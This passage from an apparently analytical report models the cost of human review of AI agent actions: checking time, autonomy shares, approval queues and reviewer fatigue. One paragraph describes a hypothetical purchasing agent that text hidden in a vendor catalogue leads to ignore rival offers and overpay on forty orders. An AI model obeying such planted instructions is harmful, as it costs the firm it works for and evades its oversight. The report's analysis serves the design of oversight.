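The $48 is the most that checking can save per quotation, and the $194 is what sound quotations are worth on average at the start. Solving for t gives

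t = ln(48k / 194r) / (k − r) ≈ 7.3 minutes.

At this length the reviewer catches about 65% of errors, and the firm earns $18 more per quotation than with no review. A three-minute review gains $12. A 15-minute review catches over 77% of errors but gains only $11. A firm that rewards reviewers only for the errors they find will push them towards the longer review. If the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute instead of a flat $5, the best length falls to about five and a half minutes.

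Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar rule for people who check AI drafts. If a draft has a probability π of containing an error, an escaped error costs K, checking removes errors at the rate κ, and each unit of the reviewer's time costs θ, the best checking time is

(1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ),

or zero if π is below θ/(κK). In their model θ reflects the other work waiting for the same reviewer. If θ is instead the $2.24 a minute that a quotation loses at the start, and K counts only errors that checking can find, the formula gives 6.9 minutes. The small difference from 7.3 arises because θ stays constant while a quotation's loss per minute slows down.

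Because of the logarithm, the best review time changes slowly with the error rate. Doubling the share of wrong quotations from 3% to 6% lengthens the best review by only three minutes, to about 10.6 minutes. As the error rate falls, the best review gets shorter until, at about 1.4%, no review of any length covers its $5 cost and the firm should stop checking.

In Lijo's model, which has the same kind of detection curve, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that escapes adds 600 minutes of work later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, a well-informed reviewer lets through the same 0.85% whether the AI errs in 4% of drafts or 2%, because she stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute of checking. The better AI saves her about three and a half minutes but leaves the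 finished work no more accurate. The escape rate drifted when Lijo tried detection curves of other shapes. His model also counts only working time, so it leaves out any value the draft loses while it waits.

A firm needs evidence before it stops checking. Under Lijo's proposed test, the quotation firm would have to check a little over 200 quotations in a row and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.4%. The test is hard to pass by design, and an agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass only about one time in eight. If the firm wanted the test to allow an occasional error, it would have to check many more quotations.

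Guessing the error rate is risky, because a reviewer who expects few errors will check less. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does can save about 12 minutes of working time per task, but dealing with the extra errors turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI system checked another's summaries of company filings. When he told the checker that the error rate was a tenth of its true level, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when he gave it the true rate, and the share of summaries in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. Human reviewers may behave differently.

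Sorting quotations by risk can earn the firm more than speeding up review. Suppose a tenth of them involve unusual products and are wrong 21% of the time, while the rest are wrong 1% of the time, which still averages 3%. If approval takes 22 minutes, reviewing every quotation earns the same $134 as reviewing none, while reviewing only the unusual ones earns about $164. This works only if the firm can recognise the risky quotations in advance, as Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers do from warning signs such as vague citations and missing calculations.

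### A formula for how much autonomy to allow

The share of actions that an agent may take without review is also a choice that a firm can try to optimise. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a formula for the expected cost per action:

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Here a is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c_r is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The factor (1 + βa) increases the harm as a rises, because an error can spread through other actions that nobody has reviewed either. (T is a cost here, not a time.)

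The cost is lowest where its slope, −c_r + h + 2βha, is zero, so the best share is

a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh).

If h is greater than c_r, the formula implies that every action should be reviewed. With β at 1.5 and h at 80% of c_r, the agent should take about 8% of its actions alone. Darapaneni and colleagues put a low-stakes agent's harm per action at a third of the review cost, and say it should take 78% of its actions alone. However, that share matches a ratio of 0.3, while a ratio of exactly one third gives 67%. The gap shows how sensitive the answer is to h, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the formula's parameters.

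The formula has no term for time, so a review that takes a minute costs the same c_r as one that takes a week. It also includes no harm from reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught every error. Both omissions bias the result towards review. In the quotation example, c_r is $5 and h is $60, so under the formula the firm would review every quotation, even if each one then waited until the next day.

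The firm can easily fill both gaps by setting h to the $48 of harm that a review prevents and adding the loss from delay to c_r. An hour's delay raises c_r from $5 to $102. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the firm should then review nothing, which agrees with the break-even rule. If β is 1.5, it should leave about 38% of quotations unreviewed. The answer depends heavily on how far errors spread, which is probably the hardest of these numbers to measure.

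### When waiting is worth more than acting

A firm may learn something while it waits, which the calculations so far leave out. Suppose an irreversible action is equally likely to gain $100 or lose $60. The firm will find out which in an hour, but by then the possible gain will have shrunk by 20%, to $80. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $60 = $20. Waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × $80 = $40, because the firm then acts only if it learns that the action will gain money.

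The option value of waiting, $20, is what remains of the $30 expected loss that the firm avoids after it gives up $10 of expected gain. More generally, suppose the action turns out well with probability q, gains G if it does and loses B if it doesn't, and a share s of the gain survives the wait. Waiting is better if

(1 − q)B > q(1 − s)G.

The same break-even rule applies here, with the news in place of a reviewer who catches every error and charges nothing. In the example, waiting is better until the possible gain has shrunk by 60%.

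Economists developed this idea for decisions that are much harder to reverse than a quotation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area whose future value is unknown. People who preserve the area can still develop it if they later learn that it has little value, but if they develop it first, they can't restore it after learning that it was valuable. The chance of learning more therefore counts against developing now, even when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs.

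McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied an irreversible project whose benefits and costs both fluctuate unpredictably. They found that under reasonable assumptions an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. An investor who goes ahead as soon as the benefits exceed the costs acts far too early, because a small fall in the benefits would leave her with a project she regrets and can't undo. The same analysis applies to scrapping a project, which is also irreversible. By this reasoning, there is a good case for delaying an AI agent's proposal to delete an old database to save a few dollars a month.

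As Horvitz and Seiver define it, the ECDA omits this benefit because the evidence E is the same in both terms. For the action worth $100 or −$60, it gives a cost of delay of $10, but waiting the hour makes the firm $20 better off. A firm that measured only how fast its actions lose value would therefore make its irreversible decisions too quickly.

Waiting has no such value if no news arrives during the hour. The same action is then worth 0.5 × $80 − 0.5 × $60 = $10 at the end of the hour, half of what it was worth at the start. Imperfect news may not justify waiting either. Waiting is worth $26 if the firm gets a forecast that is right 80% of the time, but only $19 if the forecast is right 70% of the time, which is less than the $20 from acting at once. When a request sits in a manager's inbox, the delay usually brings no news unless the manager uses the time to find something out. McDonald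 and Siegel's factor of two also depends on values that keep changing while the investor waits, and most prices and plans change little in an hour.

Option value can also favour speed, because the quick action is sometimes the one that keeps more choices open. Suppose a factory's waste may be destroying a lake. If the authorities stop the discharge and later learn that the lake was safe, the factory can start again, but if they wait for proof, the lake may be beyond saving.

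### Acting first and undoing later

If a firm can reverse an action, it may not have to choose between speed and information. In the earlier example, where the action is worth $100 or −$60, the firm could act at once and reverse the action after an hour if the news is bad. A mistake would then cost only the harm done in that hour plus the cost of reversal. If this comes to $10, acting first is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, compared with $40 for waiting and $20 for acting irreversibly.

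Writing x for the cost of a reversed mistake, acting first beats waiting if

(1 − q)x < q(1 − s)G.

In the example, a reversed mistake must therefore cost less than $20. Undoing must also be reliable. If undoing a mistake costs $10 when it works and the firm loses the full $60 when it fails, acting first is better only if undoing fails less than one time in five.

The quotation firm could send each quotation immediately, check it afterwards and withdraw it if it is wrong. Suppose a quarter of the customers who receive a wrong quotation accept it before the reviewer finds the error, and each withdrawal from the other customers costs $50 in discounts and apologies. Checking then saves about $35 per quotation, less the $5 review, and the firm earns $164. The firm would earn as much by reviewing before sending only if the review finished within six minutes.

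The plan depends on the reversibility window, the period in which the firm can undo an action before the cost of doing so starts to rise. If a hotel booking can be cancelled free until six o'clock, its window closes at six. A quotation's window closes when the customer accepts it, so the reviewer still has to be reasonably quick, even though her review no longer delays sound quotations.

Someone also has to notice a mistake before an agent repeats it many times. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that is allowed to spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Text hidden in a vendor's catalogue makes it ignore a rival's offers, and it places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The overcharge could reach about 330,000 rupees. If the agent placed two orders each working day, a daily check would have stopped it after two, limiting the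 overcharge to under 17,000 rupees. Daily checks take more of the reviewer's time than monthly ones, but they don't delay any orders.

Some actions seem reversible but turn out not to be. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data. A firm that relied on such a backup would estimate the loss from a mistaken deletion at $10 when it was really $60. Other actions can't be reversed even immediately afterwards. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the firm can apologise and ask the recipient to delete it, but it can't undo the disclosure.

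## What happens when many actions wait for the same reviewers?

If a reviewer needs five minutes per quotation and a new one arrives exactly every ten minutes, none has to wait for her. But customers don't space their requests evenly. Four may ask for a price just after ten o'clock and nobody for the next half-hour, and the reviewer can't use the quiet time to work ahead. A queue therefore forms even when she has twice as much time as the work requires.

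Utilisation measures how close reviewers are to their limit. It is the rate a at which work arrives divided by the rate m at which they can clear it, so six quotations an hour put this reviewer at 50%. At 100% or more, the queue keeps growing. The break-even rule takes an action's delay as given, but in a queue the delay depends on what else needs review, so adding a new kind of action to a firm's approval list slows down every action already on it.

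### How much value survives the queue

Suppose one reviewer takes quotations in order of arrival. Customer requests arrive independently of one another, at an average of *a* per hour. A review in progress is equally likely to finish in any minute, however long it has lasted. The reviewer clears *m* quotations an hour when she is busy. Customers leave at rate *r*, which is 0.693 per hour when the half-life is one hour.

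Start with a quotation that goes straight to the reviewer. The review finishes at the rate m and the customer leaves at the rate r, so the chance that the review finishes first is

z = m/(m + r).

With m = 12, that is 94.5%. If n other quotations are ahead, the customer has to stay through n + 1 reviews, which has probability zⁿ⁺¹.

The remaining unknown is how many quotations are ahead. Let pₙ be the share of the time that the reviewer has n quotations, including the one she is reading. Over a long period, the number rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so a × pₙ = m × pₙ₊₁. Each probability is therefore ρ = a/m times the one before. Because the probabilities add up to 1, pₙ = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. A quotation that arrives at a random moment finds n others ahead of it with this same probability. Averaging over n gives the share of value realised:

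Σ (1 − ρ)ρⁿ zⁿ⁺¹ = (1 − ρ)z/(1 − ρz) = (m − a)/(m − a + r).

The share depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, m − a, and on how fast customers leave. The average control delay, including the review itself, is 1/(m − a) hours. With m = 12, and leaving out errors and the cost of reviewing:

| Quotations per hour | Utilisation | Average control delay | Share of value realised | Total value per hour | Share within a one-hour deadline |
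|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 90% | $1,076 | 99.8% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 81% | $1,462 | 95% |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 59% | $1,299 | 63% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 42% | $964 | 39% |

Total value peaks when the AI agent drafts m + r − √(r(m + r)) quotations an hour, or about 9.7, and then falls. If a faster agent raises the number of drafts from 9 to 11 an hour and the firm still has one reviewer, the firm earns about $160 an hour less.

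The total falls because the reviewer spends more of her time on quotations whose customers have already gone. If she could see who had left and skip those quotations, the firm would realise about $1,910 an hour at 11.5 arrivals instead of $964, and the total would never fall as arrivals rose. This firm might gain more from a link that lets customers cancel a request than from a faster reviewer.

The last column of the table assumes a one-hour deadline instead. In this queue the chance that the control delay exceeds t hours is exp(−(m − a)t), so the share on time is 1 − exp(−(m − a)). Going from 6 to 9 quotations an hour lowers this share by less than five percentage points, but going from 9 to 11 lowers it by more than thirty.

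With the error figures used for the break-even rule, reviewing every quotation is worthwhile only up to about 9.6 quotations an hour. At that rate, the average delay is nearly 25 minutes. This is slightly longer than the 22-minute break-even for a fixed delay because, when value decays exponentially, a variable delay loses less value on average than a fixed delay of the same average length.

A firm shouldn't review as many as 9.6 quotations an hour, though, because at that rate the reviews gain nothing on average. If 11 quotations arrive each hour, reviewing all of them leaves the firm about $400 an hour worse off than reviewing none. If it picks a share at random and sends the rest immediately, it does best by reviewing about 6.4 an hour, which gains it about $138 an hour. Beyond that rate, the harm that one more review prevents may still outweigh the delay to that customer, but the review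 also delays every customer waiting behind them.

### Long reviews, bursts and rework

Real review times may vary more or less than the model assumes. For one reviewer and random arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo use a classic formula for the average wait before a review starts:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

Here c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. It is 1 in the quotation example, so at nine quotations an hour the wait is 3 × 1 × 5 = 15 minutes. If every review took exactly five minutes, c² would be zero and the wait would halve to 7.5 minutes. If nineteen reviews in twenty took 3 minutes and the twentieth took 43, the average would still be five minutes, but the wait would double from 15 minutes to about 30.

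Bursts of arrivals have a similar effect. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for such cases that replaces the 1 in the formula with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If an AI agent submits its quotations in batches and that measure rises to 4, the 15-minute wait grows to more than 37 minutes, even though the total amount of work is the same.

AI can also make the time each task takes more variable. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that checks AI drafts. In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, checking takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases the team misses an error that later takes about 2.3 hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. The longer wait cancels the nine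 minutes that AI saves on the average task.

AI shortens the wait when the team gets more than about 0.76 tasks an hour, because the lighter average load then matters more than the occasional long repair. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about three hours with AI and five without.

When 1.05 tasks arrive each hour, a team working by hand falls further behind, but it can keep up if it uses AI for more than about 32% of them. At 1.2 tasks an hour, no amount of AI is enough, because checking and repairs alone take more than an hour of work every hour. These results are theoretical and use illustrative figures. Bartolucci and Vivo add that a firm will overrate AI if it doesn't count the time customers or other departments spend on repairs.

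### Which action should the reviewer take first?

Suppose two actions are waiting. Action A loses $60 an hour and takes 20 minutes to review, while action B loses $30 an hour and takes 5 minutes. If the reviewer starts with A, B waits 20 minutes longer and loses $10. If she starts with B, A waits 5 minutes longer and loses $5. She should start with B, even though A loses money twice as fast.

In general, a reviewer should divide each action's loss per hour by its review time and review the action with the highest result first. For a fixed set of jobs, this is Smith's rule, from a 1956 paper on scheduling. The c-mu rule applies the same ranking when new work keeps arriving and review times are random, multiplying the cost of delay per hour, c, by the review rate, μ. Neither rule uses the value of the action, so a $50,000 order that loses $10 an hour should wait behind a $500 repair that loses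 $100 an hour if both take equally long to review.

If all the waiting actions lose the same amount per hour and take equally long to review on average, the order of review affects which actions wait longer but not the total loss. Eschenfeldt, Gross and Pippenger (2011) show in *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time in a Queueing System* that the average wait is then the same in any order. Waits vary least when reviewers take the oldest action first and most when they take the newest first. At nine quotations an hour, the wait averages 15 minutes either way, but its standard deviation is about 19 minutes with oldest first and 47 with newest first. Picking at random falls between the two, according to *M/D/1 Queues with LIFO and SIRO Policies* (2022).

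When value decays exponentially, unequal waits preserve more value than equal ones for the same average wait. The customer for a quotation that has waited two hours has only a 25% chance of still being there, while the customer for a new quotation almost certainly is. If the reviewer can't tell which customers have left, reading the new quotation first brings in more money on average.

In *An Optimal Service Ordering for a World Wide Web Server*, Dalal and Jordan study the same problem for websites whose visitors give up if a page takes too long to load. Their model has the same random arrivals, random service times and exponential decay as the quotation queue. In a companion paper, *Improving User-Perceived Performance at a World Wide Web Server*, they find that the server should always work on the request with the highest current payoff, which is the newest request if all requests start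 with the same value.

The gain for the quotation firm can be calculated. Suppose the reviewer takes the newest quotation each time she finishes one. A quotation that arrives while she is busy has to wait until she has finished the current review and dealt with everything that arrives in the meantime. Let B be the chance that the customer stays that long. The next event is either the end of the review, a new arrival or the customer's departure. A new arrival means that the customer has to outlast two such periods instead of one, so

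B = (m + aB²)/(m + a + r).

With B found from this equation, the share of value realised is z(1 − ρ + ρB). At nine quotations an hour it is 85%, compared with 81% for oldest first. At eleven it is 78% instead of 59%, and at 11.5 it is 77% instead of 42%. Based on mathematical analysis and simulation, Jordan reports much larger gains for web servers, of several orders of magnitude at high load.

If the firm knows which customers have left, the order of review makes no difference in this model, because everyone still waiting is equally valuable and equally likely to leave. The reviewer then realises about 83% of the value at 11.5 arrivals, more than with newest first. Newest first is therefore a fallback for a firm that can't find out who has left. It also makes a few customers wait a very long time and lets anyone move to the front by withdrawing a request and sending it again.

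When damage speeds up over time, the reviewer should instead take the oldest repair first. Suppose each fault does 50t² dollars of damage in t hours, as in the earlier example, and its repair waits for approval from the moment the fault starts. If nine repairs arrive an hour, the average damage per fault is about $11 when she takes the oldest first and $36 when she takes the newest first. With newest first, most of the damage comes from faults whose repairs are stuck at the back of the queue.

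Even when value decays exponentially, newest first isn't always the best order. In *Towards Maximizing Nonlinear Delay Sensitive Rewards in Queuing Systems*, Shree S, Mandal and colleagues (2022) simulated a server whose jobs were all the same length. In one set of simulations, oldest first earned more reward than newest first when jobs lasted four time steps, but less when they lasted six or more. They propose choosing the job that would have the shortest total time from arrival to completion if the server worked on it without interruption. This rule accounts for work already done, so a reviewer who is nine minutes into a ten-minute review would usually finish it. The rule did better than the standard orders when value decayed quickly, but they could prove only a limited version of that result.

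The choice is simpler when a batch has built up overnight and nothing else arrives. Shree S and colleagues prove that if all the jobs follow the same decay curve, taking the shortest first yields the most value, whatever the curve's shape. For jobs with different curves, a greedy schedule takes the best-looking job each time without planning ahead. *Efficiency-Loss of Greedy Schedules in Non-Preemptive Processing of Jobs with Decaying Value* (2009) shows that this comes close to the best possible schedule when value changes little during a single job. A quotation loses about 6% of its value in a five-minute review, so planning far ahead would probably add little here.

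### When agents can find their own answers

These rules assume that an action can't proceed without the reviewer. In Wang and colleagues' model, agents can also search for a missing answer themselves. When several agents share one manager, she answers at most one question per period and may be unavailable in some periods. Their main theoretical result is that no ranking based only on each task's own features always picks the right question to answer first.

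They show this with three tasks. Task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the firm's records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is unlikely to be there. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first while B's agent searches. Adding task C, which only the manager can resolve, reverses that order even though A and B are unchanged. She should now answer B first and let A's agent search, because that search will probably succeed and leave her free to answer C next.

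Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates the cost of the delay each pair of tasks would cause one another by sharing the manager. If both tasks need only her answer to finish, this cost is the lower of their two delay costs per period multiplied by her average time between answers. For example, if she is available half the time and the tasks lose $4 and $1 per period, the $1 task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing her costs $2. Agents that take this cost into account search more and ask her less.

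On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, the policy cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Those rules are weak baselines because they either never search or always search exactly once. A better comparison is a simpler policy that weighs searching against asking for each task separately and ignores the queue. The new policy beat it by only 1.1% on average, but the gap grew to 12% with 48 tasks. When both policies used too low an estimate of how often the manager was available, the simpler one did slightly better.

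Wang and colleagues also ran purchasing tasks with real language models, but a script played the manager. When the manager was rarely available and searching was costly, their policy cost 11% less on average than the one that ignored the queue. The average covers only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely among them. When the manager was always available and searching was costly, the two policies made the same choices and cost the same.

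### When approval comes too late

Besanson (2026) proposes *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run. Under its test for whether approval can come in time, the expected wait for a reviewer should be no longer than the action's reversibility window. If the wait is longer, the firm must hire more reviewers, send them fewer actions or block that kind of action. Besanson argues that a firm that does none of these lacks the effective human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

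The expected wait comes from a standard formula for N reviewers who share one queue:

wait = P/(Nm − a),

where P is the chance that all of them are busy. Sharing a queue helps a great deal. If two reviewers each have their own queue of nine quotations an hour, the average wait is 15 minutes. If they share one queue of eighteen, it falls to about six and a half minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. The share of value realised rises from 81% to 88%, with the same staff and the same work.

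In Besanson's worked example, an agent needs approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody decides within 600 seconds. Comparing this limit with the average wait is too lenient a test. At six requests an hour, the reviewer in the quotation example starts each review after five minutes on average, well within the limit. But 37% of requests would take longer than 600 seconds from arrival to decision, or somewhat fewer if the system removes expired requests from the queue. A firm that wants 95% of decisions within the limit needs to check the 95th percentile of the time from arrival to decision, not the average wait.

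It's also unclear why the reversibility window should set the limit in this example. The window begins when somebody carries out an action, and the purchase order is still waiting for approval, so there is nothing to undo. The relevant limits for a waiting action are its decay curve and the harm that builds up in the default state. The window matters more if the firm acts first and reviews afterwards.

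The queue formula also works for that arrangement. Suppose the quotation firm sends every quotation immediately and reviews it afterwards, and customers accept wrong quotations with a half-life of one hour. At eleven quotations an hour, 41% of the customers who receive a wrong quotation accept it before the reviewer reaches the mistake. With the earlier figures for withdrawing a quotation, the firm earns about $157 per quotation, compared with $98 if it reviews before sending and $134 if it doesn't review at all.

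If the time for approval runs out, Besanson wants the system to refuse the action. Allowing it would remove the control when reviewers are busiest. Refusal makes sense for a purchase order, since the firm can usually order again. But refusing a repair leaves the fault in place, which may be worse than a hasty fix. The safer choice depends on what happens if nothing is done, so a single rule for every action could do harm.

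Agents can also shorten the queue by learning which proposals are likely to need approval and avoiding them. Besanson claims that an overloaded team gains more from halving its requests this way than from hiring. But hiring helps more when a single reviewer receives eleven requests an hour. Halving the requests cuts the average control delay from an hour to about nine minutes, while adding a second reviewer cuts it to about six. The claim is more plausible for a large team, where one extra person adds little, and improving the agent's planning probably costs less than another salary. Besanson's analysis is theoretical and uses no data from a real approval queue.

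### Busy reviewers may catch less

The calculations above assume that the reviewer catches 80% of errors however busy she is. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's rule for checking time, she should check fewer drafts and spend less time on each as the queue grows, because each minute of checking holds up more drafts.

In a worked example, two mixes of drafts arrive at the same rate. In the safer mix, the reviewer checks any draft with more than about an 11% chance of error. In the riskier mix, more drafts need attention, so the queue is longer and the threshold rises to about 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would get about 19 minutes of checking in the safer mix and none in the riskier one. A draft with a 50% chance would get 46 minutes in the first and 13 in the second.

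The reviewer is acting rationally, and telling her to be more careful would make the queue longer. More reviewers or fewer drafts would lower the threshold again. This result is also theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, so real reviewers may not adjust their effort so neatly.

Fatigue could have a similar effect. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a system that scores the risk of a coding agent's actions and sends those above a threshold to a person. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With C at 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum after 65 reviews.

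Sending more actions to this reviewer helps at first, because fewer dangerous ones bypass review. Beyond a certain point it does harm, because the reviewer is too tired to stop them:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
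| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says that the result follows from that assumption. The 125 test actions were also unusually hard, and Turan labeled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. In most firms, a far larger share of proposals would be harmless, so the best share to review could be very different. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety if reviewers tire as Turan assumed, but it gives no evidence of how quickly they tire.

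Even if reviewers aren't exhausted, a modest drop in their catch rate lowers the maximum volume at which reviewing every quotation is worthwhile. If a busy reviewer catches 60% of wrong quotations instead of 80%, that maximum falls from 9.6 quotations an hour to about 8.4.

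## How much do slow replies cost with customers?

The quotation example assumes a half-life of 60 minutes, and the case for or against approval depends heavily on that figure. With a half-life of ten hours, the reviewer who receives eleven quotations an hour would preserve 94% of their value instead of 59%. Researchers have tried to measure how fast real customers lose interest, mostly by studying human replies, but the best-known results are the weakest.

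### The five-minute rule

The advice to answer an online enquiry within five minutes rests largely on the *MIT Lead Response Management Study* (Elkington and Oldroyd, 2007). Elkington was chief executive of InsideSales.com, which sold software for handling such enquiries, and Oldroyd was at MIT. They used three years of the software's records from six companies, covering more than 15,000 leads and more than 100,000 attempted calls. A lead was someone who filled in a form on a company's website and whom the company called at least once.

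The study measured two outcomes, contact and qualification. A contact was a call that reached a live person and lasted at least two to six minutes, depending on the company. A lead qualified if the person agreed to enter the sales process, for example by making an appointment. Each company recorded this in its own way. The study didn't cover purchases.

| Time before the call | Fall in the odds of contact | Fall in the odds of qualifying |
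|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes instead of 5 | 5 times | 4 times |
| 30 minutes instead of 5 | 100 times | 21 times |
| Over the first hour | more than 10 times | more than 6 times |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the people a firm calls after five minutes agree to an appointment, the odds are 1 to 1. Odds 21 times lower are 1 to 21, a chance of about 4.5%. The last row shows a smaller fall than the row above it, presumably because it compares whole hours, which averages the very fast calls with slower ones.

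Contacts fall with delay because someone who has just filled in a form is probably still near the phone, but half an hour later may be in a meeting. This may not apply to an emailed quotation, since the customer doesn't have to answer the phone to receive it.

Elkington and Oldroyd also found that after 20 hours each further call lowered the odds of success, and wondered whether late calls put people off. But the people a firm is still calling by then are often those who didn't answer earlier calls, and they would be hard to reach at any hour.

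In the Harvard Business Review article *The Short Life of Online Sales Leads*, Oldroyd, McElheran and Elkington (2011) argued that most companies respond far too slowly. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) reports that they studied 1.25 million leads at 2,241 American companies, though the two numbers may come from separate samples. It also reports that firms that replied within an hour were seven times as likely to qualify a lead as those that waited an hour longer, and 60 times as likely as those that waited a day or more.

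Other retellings misreport the two studies. itbehere's *The Five-Minute Window* treats the 2011 article as the published version of the six-company study. eChai Ventures' *The Short Life of Online Sales Leads* gives a figure of 2.24 million leads, apparently mistaking the number of companies for a number of leads. Workato's *Is Your Lead Follow-Up Working* credits the Harvard Business Review with a tenfold drop in contacts after five minutes, but in 2007 Elkington and Oldroyd reported that drop for the first hour. Digital Applied adds that many of the "studies" quoted online only restate the 2007 data, so the number of places a firm finds the claim overstates the evidence for it.

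Much of this evidence also comes from companies that profit from it. Leads360, another software seller, announced in Claims Journal (2010) that firms calling within a minute achieved a "391% improvement". Sellers' data can still be accurate, but they have little reason to look for other explanations.

### When firms call their best leads first

The other explanations matter because nobody chose at random which leads to call quickly. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 enquiries, and how soon it calls has no effect on whether anyone agrees to an appointment. A hundred enquiries come from serious buyers, 60% of whom will agree. The other 900 come from people who are only browsing, 2% of whom will agree.

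The sales staff can often recognise a serious buyer, because the form gives a company address or asks about a specific model. They call 100 people at once, of whom 80 are serious, and leave the rest until later:

| | Serious buyers | Browsers | Appointments | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called at once | 80 | 20 | 48.4 | 48% |
| Called later | 20 | 880 | 29.6 | 3.3% |

The odds of an appointment are about 28 times higher for this firm's quick calls, compared with 21 times in the 2007 study, even though calling slowly loses the firm no appointments. If the firm chose the 100 quick calls at random, 7.8% of both the quick and slow groups would agree to an appointment, and speed would no longer appear to matter.

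Comparing firms with one another raises the same problem. A company that answers within the hour may also have better salespeople, lower prices or more stock. Time of day can mislead too. In the 2007 data, calls between four and six in the afternoon reached people more than twice as often as calls just before noon, so an enquiry that happens to wait until a bad hour looks like one that spoiled with age. (Emergency services tend to have the opposite bias, because they reach the worst cases first.)

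None of this proves that speed has no effect on sales. But the hundredfold figure can't serve as an estimate of it.

### Freelancers who reply late

Much better evidence at the scale of minutes and hours comes from Fiverr, a marketplace where people hire freelancers. Hart, VanEpps and colleagues, in *Speed is a Signal*, analysed about 11.66 million records and related the time a freelancer took to answer an employer's message to whether the employer then bought the service. The outcome is a purchase, which the lead studies lacked. Converted from their regression coefficients, the falls in the odds of a purchase, compared with the fastest replies, were:

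| Time before the reply | Fall in the odds of a purchase |
|---|---|
| 1–5 minutes | 15% |
| 6–10 minutes | 29% |
| 11–30 minutes | 38% |
| 31–60 minutes | 46% |
| 1–24 hours | 57% |
| More than 24 hours | 87% |

Vanderbilt University's *Go ahead and reply to that email right now* (2026) describes the same result as a 46% decrease in the chance of being hired after an hour and roughly 90% after a day. These figures appear to be decreases in the odds rather than the probability, but the two decreases are almost the same when few messages lead to a purchase.

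Speed matters here, though far less than in the lead studies. The odds are about 27% lower in the 11–30 minute band than in the 1–5 minute band. The 2007 figure for a similar comparison was a 21-fold difference, which is equivalent to a 95% fall.

Reply times on Fiverr weren't random either. A freelancer who badly wants a job may reply within seconds and also write a better message. Hart and colleagues compared jobs within the same service category, and in further regressions controlled for order size and the seller's standing on the site. The fall for a reply after 31–60 minutes stayed between 45% and 48%. These adjustments can't capture how well a freelancer suited a particular job, so selection may still explain some of the effect.

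They therefore ran experiments in which they set the reply time themselves. In one, 1,784 participants rated how likely they would be to hire a caterer or a doctor who answered either within an hour or at the end of the day. The quick caterer scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the slow one, and the quick doctor only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher. A quick caterer with a low customer rating also scored higher than a slow one with a high rating, 5.28 to 4.84. The experiment supports the claim that delay itself matters, but it can't confirm the 46% because nobody spent real money.

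Customers can also punish a delay they expected. In a pilot study of copyeditors and photographers, only about 5% of people in the employer's role thought most providers would reply within an hour, and half expected an answer the same day. A firm that asked its customers how soon they expect a quotation could wrongly conclude that taking an afternoon to approve one is harmless.

Competition explains only part of the loss. George Mason University's *Why quick responders have the edge on the job hunt* (2026) reports that slow replies still hurt a freelancer's chances when the employer had contacted no one else. In the experiments, people took a quick reply as a sign that the person would be attentive later, which made them more willing to hire. On Fiverr, delay mattered less to first-time buyers. For them, the odds fell by about 34% when a reply took 31–60 minutes, compared with 47% for other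 buyers.

This mechanism may not carry over to AI agents. Hart and colleagues found no benefit from a fast reply when they described it as an automatic response. A customer who knows that software wrote the quotation can't judge from its speed how attentive the firm's staff are. Waiting an hour for approval would then still lose the firm some customers to rivals, but it wouldn't make the staff seem less attentive. The Fiverr figures may therefore be too high for an openly automated agent.

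Fiverr's freelancers kept 43% of their odds when they replied after 1–24 hours. If the odds had halved every hour, they would have fallen by more than 98% after six hours. A mixture of impatient and patient customers would produce this slower decline.

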